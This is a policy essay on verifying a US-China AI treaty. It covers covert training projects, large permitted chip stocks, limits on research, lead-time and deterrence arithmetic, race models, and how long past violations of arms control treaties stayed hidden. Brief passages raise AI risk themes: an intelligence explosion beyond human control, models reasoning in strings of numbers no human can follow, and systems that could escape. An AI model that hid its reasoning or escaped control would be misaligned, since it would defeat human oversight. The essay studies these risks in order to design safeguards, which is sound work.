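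The main objection is that algorithms leak, and under Plan A companies must publish their research anyway, so a covert project could read it. The forecasters accept this, and it is one reason they prefer to make progress through compute, since a covert project could use published ideas but not a new legal data centre. They would steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy or that only work at large scale, such as huge collections of training tasks or software designed for particular chips. One commenter thought that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case a small project would gain little from most of the research it read.

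The remaining tenth could still matter if it included a radically more efficient way of learning. By one common estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of a single H100. Half a million H100s would be plenty for anyone who discovered how to use them as efficiently as a brain uses its neurons. The forecasters reply that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like systems, and that sudden leaps that need little compute have been rare. This is a fair argument about any one year but a weaker one over a decade, especially if millions of capable AI systems are looking for such a leap.

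If AI systems run the experiments and write the code, a covert project also needs fewer people, and so has fewer potential informants. Running those systems uses chips that could otherwise be training the model, so a small project cannot automate everything at once. But its leaders would rather use chips for this than hire a hundred researchers who might talk.

### Large permitted stocks and open breakout

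Tom Davidson makes the opposite criticism of Plan A in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The dry tinder is the huge stock of chips that the deal would allow. Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that humans lose control of progress. Plan A holds back software just before that point while the world keeps building data centres. If the deal then broke down, the explosion would have far more chips to draw on than if nobody had signed.

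The numbers come from the forecasters' own scenario, in which they assume total compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson calculates that if every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, it would go 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

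Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms and an international body decides which ones are too dangerous to use. The banned algorithms would accumulate in public, so a state that broke the deal could also start using all of them at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips to do this would grow through the 2030s, and each would have a reason to break the deal first if it suspected that another was about to.

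A year's work may not fit into a day, however. In a reply to a reposted copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, one reader pointed out that some steps take a fixed time: if an experiment needs a week to give a result, extra chips won't deliver the result sooner. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much this matters. If a fraction f of the work cannot go faster and the rest goes s times faster, a job that once took a year takes

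365 × (f + (1 − f)/s) days.

With f at only 5%, the explosion would take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. Nineteen days is still very little time for a government to confirm what is happening and decide what to do, but it is about thirty times Davidson's figure. Nobody knows the right value of f, and AI systems might find ways around many of the slow steps.

The forecasters knew of the problem before they published, and their answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons, and their chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. Chinese data centres would be in Canada under the same arrangement with the United States. A state that broke the deal would lose its chips before it could benefit from them. The forecasters think this makes the large stock of compute tolerable,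 and they want that stock because they think compute is the safer route to better AI. Bigger models can be made to reason in readable words, whereas a more efficient design might reason in strings of numbers that no human can follow.

Davidson agrees that this safety benefit is large but doubts that the threat would work. Detection within days might not be fast enough, and a state could copy its models and algorithms to safety before the missiles arrived. Davidson's biggest doubt is whether the other side would act at all. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to choose between joining the race and carrying out the threat, which would also mean losing its own data centres. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would have far more of them. Davidson calculates that carrying out the threat in 2040 would therefore reduce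 China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. To keep the defector from rebuilding quickly, the attack would also have to hit chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

Davidson would therefore do the opposite and start by freezing the number of chips while letting software improve slowly. Open breakout would take longer because there would be less compute to seize. Covert breakout would probably take less time, because software leaks to hidden projects and they would be competing against fewer legal chips. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer, but argues for starting with a freeze because it keeps options open. Governments could add data centres later, but they would struggle to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of them. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2040, has since listed a version of the plan that mainly limits compute among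 the alternatives worth working out, and notes that it would be easier to enforce.

How to settle the dispute depends on what negotiators expect to go wrong. A large legal industry is useful protection if hidden clusters are likely to survive and grow, but it becomes the main danger if the deal itself is likely to fail, which the forecasters give a 50% chance.

### Restricting research as well as chips

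MIRI would restrict both chips and research, largely because its researchers don't expect to find every chip. Their highest estimate is 500,000 missing H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within a week. They expect the number to fall over time as hidden chips wear out and inspectors find more. Unless research slows, however, better algorithms could more than offset that decline. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a hidden stock that lost half its chips in a year would still be three times as productive at the end of the year as at the start.

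Limits on chips would slow research somewhat, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, though they don't need many. MIRI cites an early study of recent advances in AI in which about two-thirds used less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP for their experiments. Chip limits would therefore block only about a third of such advances, even if every state obeyed them. The study has many caveats, and an idea that works in a small test may still need to be tested in a large run. MIRI's whitelist of approved training methods would make such a run hard to carry out on monitored chips.

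MIRI thinks restricting research directly looks feasible because probably only hundreds of the 5,000 or so technical staff at the leading AI companies are critical. Its guess, which it describes as a gut estimate, is that algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. Under the sixfold estimate, that would mean a gain of about 1.8 times a year. After a year, the 290-day run would take 160 days instead of 48, and it would be nearly eight years before a developer could do with 10^24 FLOP, the cap, what takes 10^26 today.

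To check compliance, the United States and China could each place auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research and now only build products from existing models. American nuclear power plants offer a precedent, as each has two resident government inspectors. MIRI admits it still lacks a workable definition of the research it wants to forbid. This is a serious gap because work that makes a product run smoothly is hard to distinguish from work that makes a model more capable. A sceptic in the *AI 2040* discussion imagined a company publishing a harmless-looking improvement to its model's manner, which rivals copy before any regulator realises that it also made the model smarter. The sceptic also doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and trusted them far more to control chips and factories.

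Some people would go further and forbid researchers to share their findings, as the United States has long done with sensitive radar and nuclear work. Even if this kept the findings from the public, it might not keep them from the two governments. If each had officials in the other's laboratories, both would learn of a very efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret. One of the Plan A forecasters objected that secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI systems were safe. Plan A relies on publication partly to discourage research, since a company can't profit much from a discovery it has to give away. But Romeo Dean, another of the forecasters, has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than openness.

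Automated research weakens MIRI's plan more than anything else, because auditors can keep track of 500 people but not of copies of a model that does the same work. MIRI gives this as a main reason to reach an agreement soon, since nobody knows when AI systems will be able to take over the research.

A long freeze would also leave governments unsure how far a hidden project could have got, and therefore how much breakout time remained. One suggestion is to run an official "shadow" project, closely supervised and limited to as many chips as a cheater might have, to find out what such a cheater could achieve. MIRI has mixed feelings about this. It would resemble companies hiring hackers to test their own systems, but it would mean doing the dangerous research that the treaty exists to prevent.

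## The lead: how being ahead or behind changes the incentive to comply

The lead is the time the follower would need, at its present pace, to reach what the leader can do today. How much a hidden project matters depends on where its owner started. A state three years behind could run one for a long time and still be behind, while a state three months behind might use the same chips to overtake everyone. Governments also judge the same treaty differently depending on their position, because the one ahead fears losing its place by stopping and the one behind fears having to stay there.

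### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates put the best American models more than half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November 2026, put the lead at six to nine months. The American Enterprise Institute reported that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing the gap was about seven months. Brookings puts it at several months or more. A Stanford University study, however, concluded that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

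Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The Stanford researchers looked at model size, research output and citations as well as performance. Comparisons of released models also leave out the ones companies keep to themselves, and American companies had powerful unreleased models in 2026. The researcher Lennart Heim told Time that the best metrics are numbers that aren't available.

The gap in chips is wider. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The gap in new production is even wider. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on assumptions that favour Huawei. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's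 best, and thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

To compare a lead in chips with a detection lag, one has to convert it into time. If the leader has r times as much compute and the follower's stock grows by a factor of g each year, the lead in years is

ln r / ln g.

With a sevenfold gap, the lead is 2.8 years if China's stock doubles every year and 1.8 years if it triples. Both growth rates are invented, but either gives a much longer lead than six to nine months.

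A country with much more compute can have only slightly better models, because a model's quality depends on how much compute one project has, and a country's chips are spread over many projects. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, used this to explain why five times as much compute might put America only three to six months ahead. At the time, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China has 15% of the world's total and gathers most of it into a single national project. That project would have 10% of the world's total, at least as much as OpenAI.

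A lead in research is harder to measure and easier to lose. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms make training about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a company six months ahead would train about 2.4 times as efficiently as its rival. A few departing employees could take much of that advantage with them. The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers competing along other lines of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of government policy.

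The lead that a treaty preserves depends on what the treaty limits. A ban on large training runs could keep the gap between models from changing while letting the follower buy chips. A freeze on chips would keep the leader's sevenfold advantage but do little to stop research from leaking.

### The lead-time problem

A leader deciding whether to sign could reason as follows:

1. Whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI gains a lasting advantage.
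2. Complying with the treaty stops the leader's progress.
3. The follower can cheat without being noticed.
4. The follower gains ground faster than others can catch and stop it.

If all four hold, the leader risks giving up a lasting advantage by complying. This is the lead-time problem, and it explains why a government might refuse a treaty even if it would prefer a world in which everyone stopped.

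Whether being first brings a lasting advantage depends mostly on what AI turns out to be. In an essay for Lawfare, a legal and security site, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib describe a race whose participants believe that the winner will rule the world. Winning could bring military dominance that no rival could challenge, and the country in second place could be destroyed if war broke out. Anthropic, which sells some of the leading models, argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms for AI. But the United States' four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons, which ended when the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, did not turn into permanent dominance.

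People who expect AI to be different usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which a small lead could become a huge one. Without such an explosion, a leader that fell six months behind could catch up again. A Brookings commentary applies this reasoning to chip exports, arguing that the Trump administration may be right to loosen its controls if superintelligence is not imminent.

Compliance may not stop the leader entirely, because it keeps its existing models and, under many treaty designs, its chips and engineers. If it could restart within weeks of discovering a violation, it would have seven times the follower's compute. A stricter treaty makes restarting harder, because the leader's research teams would have broken up and its chip factories might have closed. Strict limits therefore give the leader some protection from a rival's cheating but also weaken its ability to respond.

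Some writers doubt that the United States would lose its lead by stopping. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) holds that it would not, but calls for serious efforts to secure Chinese restraint in return. The essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down even without an agreement, given that only one country can currently produce a frontier model. Followers often move quickly because they can see what worked for the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have to find its own way and could not keep up its present pace.

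Cheating would be hardest to hide at sites that inspectors can enter. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working beside a company's staff, questioning them and examining the hardware. These inspectors would be very unlikely to miss an unapproved training run. But a cheater could use an undeclared site, where there would be no inspectors.

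### How long a lead lasts against a cheater

Whether the follower gains ground faster than others can stop it is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the leader is L months ahead when both sides sign. The leader stops, and the follower continues in secret at s times its earlier pace. In t months it makes as much progress as it used to make in s × t months, so it draws level when s × t = L, or after L/s months. If the others need a detection lag D and a response time R to stop it, the leader stays ahead as long as

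s × (D + R) < L.

A cheater that starts six months behind would draw level after 24 months at quarter speed, or after six months at full speed. The table shows how much of the others' lead would remain once they had stopped the violation. A minus sign means the cheater is ahead.

| Cheater's speed | Stopped after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
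| One tenth | 5.7 months | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| One quarter | 5.3 months | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| One half | 4.5 months | 3 | 0 | −6 |
| Full speed | 3 months | 0 | −6 | −18 |

The cheater's speed matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. Halving the number of hidden chips slows the cheater, which helps the leader even if nobody finds the remaining chips any sooner. Under the AI Futures Project's untested rule that speed grows as compute^0.7, a secret project running at a quarter of the follower's pre-treaty speed would need about 14% of the follower's pre-treaty compute.

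Detection lags vary, so a leader would want to know how often the condition holds. With the three invented monitoring channels, which together expose 19% of hidden projects a month, and a response time of three months, governments have 21 months to find a quarter-speed cheater and succeed in 99% of cases. They have nine months at half speed and succeed in 85% of cases. At full speed, they have three months and succeed in 46%. If a careful project ran only a 5% risk of exposure each month, these success rates would fall to 66%, 37% and 14%.

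The lead is also uncertain. A government that believes it is six months ahead may be only three months ahead, in which case a cheater working at quarter speed catches up in one year instead of two. A cautious government would plan on the low estimate, which could now be close to zero if the Stanford researchers are right.

Some treaties would let the follower close the gap without cheating. Suppose a treaty caps every country's models at the leader's present capabilities. The leader has to stop, but a follower six months behind may keep developing and, at its usual pace, will reach the cap in six months. L is then zero, so any secret progress beyond the cap, s × (D + R), puts the cheater ahead. Because the treaty entitles the follower to catch up, negotiators should count the lead as gone from the day they sign. The limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November would raise this problem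 if a treaty applied them equally to every country.

MIRI's draft mostly avoids it, because its cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what both countries have already used. Neither could legally train a larger model to match the other's best. Better algorithms would still reduce the existing lead by allowing more capable models to be trained under the same cap.

### When cheating is a bad bet

A treaty can also hold because a government expects cheating to fail. Let G be what it would gain by cheating successfully, compared with complying, and C the penalty if the others catch it in time to deny it that gain. The penalty could range from sanctions to sabotage of the hidden site. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth

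(1 − p) × G − p × C

on average. That is negative, and cheating fails to pay, when

p > G / (G + C).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, a detection chance above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is four times the penalty, the chance has to exceed 80%, and if the gain is 99 times the penalty, it has to exceed 99%. The required chance therefore depends heavily on whether being first brings a lasting advantage, because a trade embargo would do little to deter a government that expects to win permanent dominance.

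Late detection makes deterrence harder. A cheater caught after finishing its model may keep part of the benefit, say a fraction k of G. The detection chance then has to exceed

G / ((1 − k) × G + C).

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, the chance of detection needed to deter a cheater rises from 50% to 67% when the cheater keeps half its gain even when caught. If what it keeps is worth more than the penalty, the required chance exceeds 100%, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

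A long lead helps here too, because a cheater that would still be behind when caught has less to gain. In the half-speed example above, the 85% chance of timely detection would deter any cheater whose gain was less than about 5.7 times the penalty. The careful project, with a 37% chance of timely detection, would be deterred only if its gain was less than about 0.6 times the penalty. These figures assume that leaders weigh gains and losses evenly and know the odds. In reality, leaders act on their own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be far too low if they are confident in their security service.

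### Racing and sharing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how the size of a lead changes behaviour when there is no treaty. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

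Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. That would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It has no reason to cut corners as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e.

In this model, the leader can be as safe as its lead divided by the enmity, up to complete safety. With a lead of 0.3, it runs a 70% risk of disaster at an enmity of 1 and a 40% risk at an enmity of 0.5. If its lead shrinks, the leader gives up some of its precautions.

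More information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both teams know both. A team that learns its rival is close has a reason to hurry. Inspections that revealed how close the two countries were, without stopping either, could have the same effect. But Armstrong and colleagues find that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skipping precautions matters more than skill.

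*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two competing states that can wait before deploying a technology. They gain knowledge by chance over time, and the technology is completely safe only at the highest of three knowledge levels. Below that level, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The winner loses nothing, the loser loses e, and both lose 1 if there is a disaster.

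In this model, a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. A follower with little hostility, or with technology too poor to win, waits until it has caught up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. A hostile follower whose inferior technology has a fair chance of working deploys it at once despite the risk. The leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. If the hostile follower catches up, the danger falls because it can get the same performance with less risk. For a treaty, this suggests that a longer American lead would not always make Chinese cheating less likely. China might give up on a hidden project if it had no hope of catching up, but it might take greater risks if it were behind and still had a chance of winning.

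A third model, in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, preliminary draft), describes a bargain designed so that both sides would keep it without an enforcer. The leader continues its research and the follower stops. Every time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to what they would have done without it. The follower gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader can be sure of reaching the decisive breakthrough first. Both avoid the accidents that the follower's research might have caused.

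The draft's main example gives each round of research a 40% chance of a discovery, and each discovery a 10% chance of being the decisive one. After that, the winner gains 1 in every round and the loser pays 4. The size of the gap then determines what happens:

| Gap between the two | Result |
|---|---|
| One discovery | The follower breaks the deal because it has a good chance of winning |
| Two discoveries | Both keep the deal |
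| Three or more | The leader breaks the deal because it would probably win anyway |

So the gap must be neither too small nor too large. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. If the penalty for losing is 1 per round instead of 4, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share anything. The narrow range also depends on how valuable ordinary AI advances are. If they are worth little, a follower that is far enough behind drops out on its own, so a large gap is enough to prevent a race.

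Stafford and Trager also consider a case where the follower can do research in secret and only an accident would reveal it. Some bargains collapse, but others survive, for instance when the breakthrough is many rounds away or accidents are very harmful. Paying the follower to stay out sometimes works where sharing technology does not, but it can also fail because, as the gap widens, the leader will eventually have no reason to keep paying. The follower foresees this and returns to the race before the payments stop, and the leader, foreseeing that, never starts paying. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to be a threat.

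Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first negotiated a plain ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that American intelligence had thought could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers then added a commitment to share civil nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of civil technology for a promise not to build weapons. Some studies have also found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

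AI fits this bargain less well. Power stations and bombs use related knowledge, but a government can share a reactor design without handing over a bomb. A better training method, however, may improve a medical model and a forbidden one equally. The leader could instead let the follower use its models over a network without revealing how they work. The bargain also leaves the leader free to develop the most dangerous technology, which MIRI's treaty is meant to stop everyone from doing. Nobody knows how to convert two discoveries into months, so we can't use the model to judge whether a lead of six to nine months is too small, too large or about right.

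### What the follower wants

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI progress and use that threat to get an agreement that slows both countries down.

A follower may reject a treaty that fixes its place behind the leaders, as Japan did. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan signed, but gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Similar resentment has appeared in the AI debate. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) cites Chinese experts who think that Americans for and against a slowdown share the aim of containing China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so this is weak evidence of what Chinese officials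 believe, but those officials would have to answer such objections at home if they signed a treaty.

The follower compares a treaty with the future it expects without one. If it expects to fall further behind, it may welcome a freeze because the leader would have to stop too. The forecast that Huawei's output will fall from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's would support that expectation. If the follower expects to catch up soon, as the Stanford study might suggest, a freeze would lock in a disadvantage that was about to end. A threat to throttle makes the follower more likely to fall further behind without a deal, and so makes a deal more attractive.

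But the threat works only if the United States still has something to withhold. If Beijing expects American chip restrictions to continue whatever it signs, it has no reason to make concessions in exchange for their removal. Goldstein and Salib's plan therefore depends on China believing that the United States would carry out the threat if there were no deal and relent if there were one. Throttling could also increase hostility, which makes the race more dangerous in the models of both Armstrong and colleagues and Stafford and colleagues.

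The follower also has to worry about the leader cheating. With seven times as much compute, the United States could hide 5% of its chips and have a secret stock equal to 35% of everything China owns. It also starts closer to any decisive breakthrough. Suppose that breakthrough is M months of normal American progress away. If American cheating proceeds at s times the normal pace, China is safe only as long as

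s × (D + R) < M.

If a breakthrough were six months away at full speed and an American project violating the treaty ran at half speed, China would have a year to detect and stop it. China could not rely on a lead of its own to make up for a late discovery, so it would have good reason to demand inspections of American sites at least as strict as those it accepted itself.

The two sides' demands conflict most directly over the cap. Letting China climb to the American level would answer the complaint about second place, but it would eliminate the lead that makes a late discovery tolerable to Washington. One compromise would be to let China climb gradually as monitoring improves. If a cheater advances at quarter speed, each month of lead given up leaves four fewer months to detect and stop the cheating. Reducing the lead from six months to three would cut the time available from 24 months to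 12.

### If the prize is dangerous

The incentives above depend on a government wanting to win the race. Some people argue that winning a race to uncontrollable AI would gain the winner nothing. Before Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress argued that time is the scarcest resource for AI control, and that the United States and China could create more of it by acting together. A government that accepted these arguments would see less to gain from a secret project.

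Suppose success is worth V if the AI stays under control, and that the project adds a chance r of a disaster costing H. The gain from cheating is then

G = (1 − r) × V − r × H.

If V and H are equal, a 25% risk of disaster halves the gain and a 50% risk removes it. With a penalty worth half of V, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 67% when there is no risk to 50% when the risk is 25%. If H is four times V, a 20% risk is enough to remove the gain.

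Stafford and colleagues find a similar effect. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states deploy their most powerful technology if the risk of disaster at each attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the follower can hold back, and above 20% both can. At higher enmity, they hold back only when the risk is greater. Safety research could therefore make a disaster more likely overall if it cut the risk from, say, 21% to 16%, because both states might then deploy a technology they would otherwise have left alone.

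Fear of disaster also deters only the governments that feel it, so monitoring has to be good enough to deter the one that worries least. The leaders of a covert project may believe that their own engineers can control a system that others can't, or that a rival will take the same risk anyway, in which case abstaining would not make them much safer. They may also aim for a weaker system that poses little risk of escape but still helps with cyberattacks or weapons design. Suppose one government puts the chance of disaster at 40% and another, looking at the same evidence, puts it at 5%. With V and H equal and the same penalty of half V, a 29% chance of detection would deter the first government, but deterring the second would take 64%, almost as much as if it had no fear at all.

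## How long past treaty violations and chip smuggling stayed hidden

The monthly chances of detection used so far are invented, because nobody has monitored an AI treaty. Violations of older arms control agreements provide real detection lags. The table covers six cases from four countries. Each lag ends at the point when another government or the IAEA had usable evidence.

| Case | Began | First suspicion | Public confirmation | Detection lag | What exposed it |
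|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | 1979–80, if not earlier | 1992 | 14½ years | A defector |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | After September 1979 | July 1983 | 1989 | Under 4 years | Satellite images |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Late 1980s | July 1991 | About 9 years | Inspections after a lost war, helped by a defector |
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | May 1992 | Mid-1992 | Early 1993 | Months | Samples that contradicted the declaration |
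| Iran's plant at Natanz | About 2000 | By August 2002 | February 2003 | About 2 years | An exile group's public tip |
| Iran's plant at Fordow | 2006–07 | Before 2009, in secret | September 2009 | At most 3 years | Foreign intelligence |

Some of the starting dates are open to dispute. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration about its plutonium within months, but North Korea had begun separating that plutonium in about 1989, before inspections began. Iran's agreement with the IAEA required it to report a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building the Natanz plant was not yet a breach. But Iran had already broken the agreement by failing to report uranium it imported in 1991, and the lag is about 11 years if counted from then.

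In the earlier example of a 12-month breakout, governments need evidence within nine months. Only the North Korean project was discovered that quickly. But the projects in the table were also slow, and most had not succeeded when other governments found them. No state is publicly known to have acquired nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Lags of several years were tolerable because building a bomb in secret took even longer, whereas a hidden AI project with enough chips might need only months.

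### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet germ weapons programme had the longest lag before exposure and did the most in that time. The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of the programme in late 1971, months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975. Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a large test range on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and delivery systems. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

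Britain's first draft of the convention provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed that provision. The long lag therefore shows how well a closed state could hide violations from foreign intelligence when there were no inspectors.

In April 1979 anthrax killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. The news reached the West that autumn. Western analysts had missed every earlier clue, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*. But the *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, written in March 1980 by the American Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee, describes the site as one that had "long been suspected". The committee had some reason to avoid looking surprised, but it was writing in secret for its own government, so at least some analysts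 had probably suspected this one site earlier. Nobody in the West seems to have grasped the size of the programme.

The committee concluded that there was a high probability of an active weapons programme at Sverdlovsk. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved biological weapons stocks but not that the site was currently producing them. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and the official news agency TASS answered the American accusations with an article called "A Germ of Lying" (quoted in the National Security Archive's collection of documents on the outbreak). Independent proof came only in 1994, when *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* mapped where the victims had lived and worked and found most of them in a narrow zone downwind from the military facility.

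The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989. America and Britain did not protest jointly until 14 May 1990, according to Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. Leitenberg puts the protest in mid-March, but Hoffman relies on notes that a Soviet deputy foreign minister took at the time. Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times by July 1991, and Soviet leaders kept denying it. British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but Russia then let talks on access to its military laboratories collapse. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that even Biopreparat's managers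 were not cleared to know about decisions at the top. A defector from a well-run AI project might likewise describe the work but not know who had ordered it.

Leitenberg also describes a false alarm that the United States created. It ended its germ weapons programme in November 1969, but for more than a year afterwards a double agent working for American agencies told Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year. Nobody knows whether the false story influenced the Soviet Union's decision to expand its own programme. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, but failing to find a hidden project does little to reassure a government that already believes it exists.

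### The Krasnoyarsk radar

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of their territory, facing outward, which made the radars harder to use for directing a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union nevertheless built one deep in Siberia. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) dates the government's decision to build it to September 1979.

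An American satellite first detected the Soviet radar building in July 1983, after several years of construction. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The finished structure was 30 storeys high. A data centre is much smaller and looks like many other industrial buildings.

The Soviet Union could not deny that the radar existed, so it argued about what the radar was for. The treaty exempted radars that track objects in space, and Moscow claimed that this was one. Podvig rejects the claim because the radar was of the same type as two early-warning radars elsewhere in the country. In December 1986 a Soviet official conceded in an internal note, now in a collection at George Washington University, that the antenna faced the wrong way. In July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control expert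 still insisted publicly that the station was for tracking space objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, finally called it an open violation in a 1989 speech, covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Demolition began in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

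So the first signal took less than four years to appear, and the admission took another six. The discovery still came before the radar was operating. American analysts expected the radar to start operating in 1987, but the Soviet Union stopped work on it that October, and it never went into service.

The dispute over its purpose lasted so long because the treaty's rule on location had an exception based on purpose. An AI treaty that banned large undeclared clusters except for uses such as weather forecasting would invite the same argument. MIRI's draft avoids this by requiring owners to declare every cluster above a set limit, whatever its use.

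### Secret nuclear sites

Iraq was under IAEA inspection throughout the 1980s. Inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no routine right to enter. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. A defector and satellite images helped them find the enrichment equipment, and in late June they photographed some of it on trucks as Iraqi soldiers tried to drive it away. Iraq admitted to the programme days later, but it would have stayed hidden longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait.

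In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, and let the IAEA take samples. Inspectors could date the samples because about 4.7% of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 each year, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation instead of one. American satellite images then showed what appeared to be hidden waste sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded to inspect them. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Early detection had left 13 years for diplomacy, but diplomacy did not prevent the test.

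In August 2002 an Iranian exile group publicly identified the site at Natanz. IAEA officials visited six months later, and samples taken there in 2003 contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on imported equipment, which the IAEA later found largely plausible. But by then the samples had forced Iran to disclose far more about its suppliers and past experiments.

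American, British and French intelligence found Iran's Fordow plant while it was still being built inside a mountain. They kept the discovery secret until September 2009, when Iran, apparently aware that others knew, wrote to the IAEA about the site. The three governments announced their findings four days later. Outsiders who dated the discovery by that announcement would have overestimated how long detection took.

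### Which evidence worked

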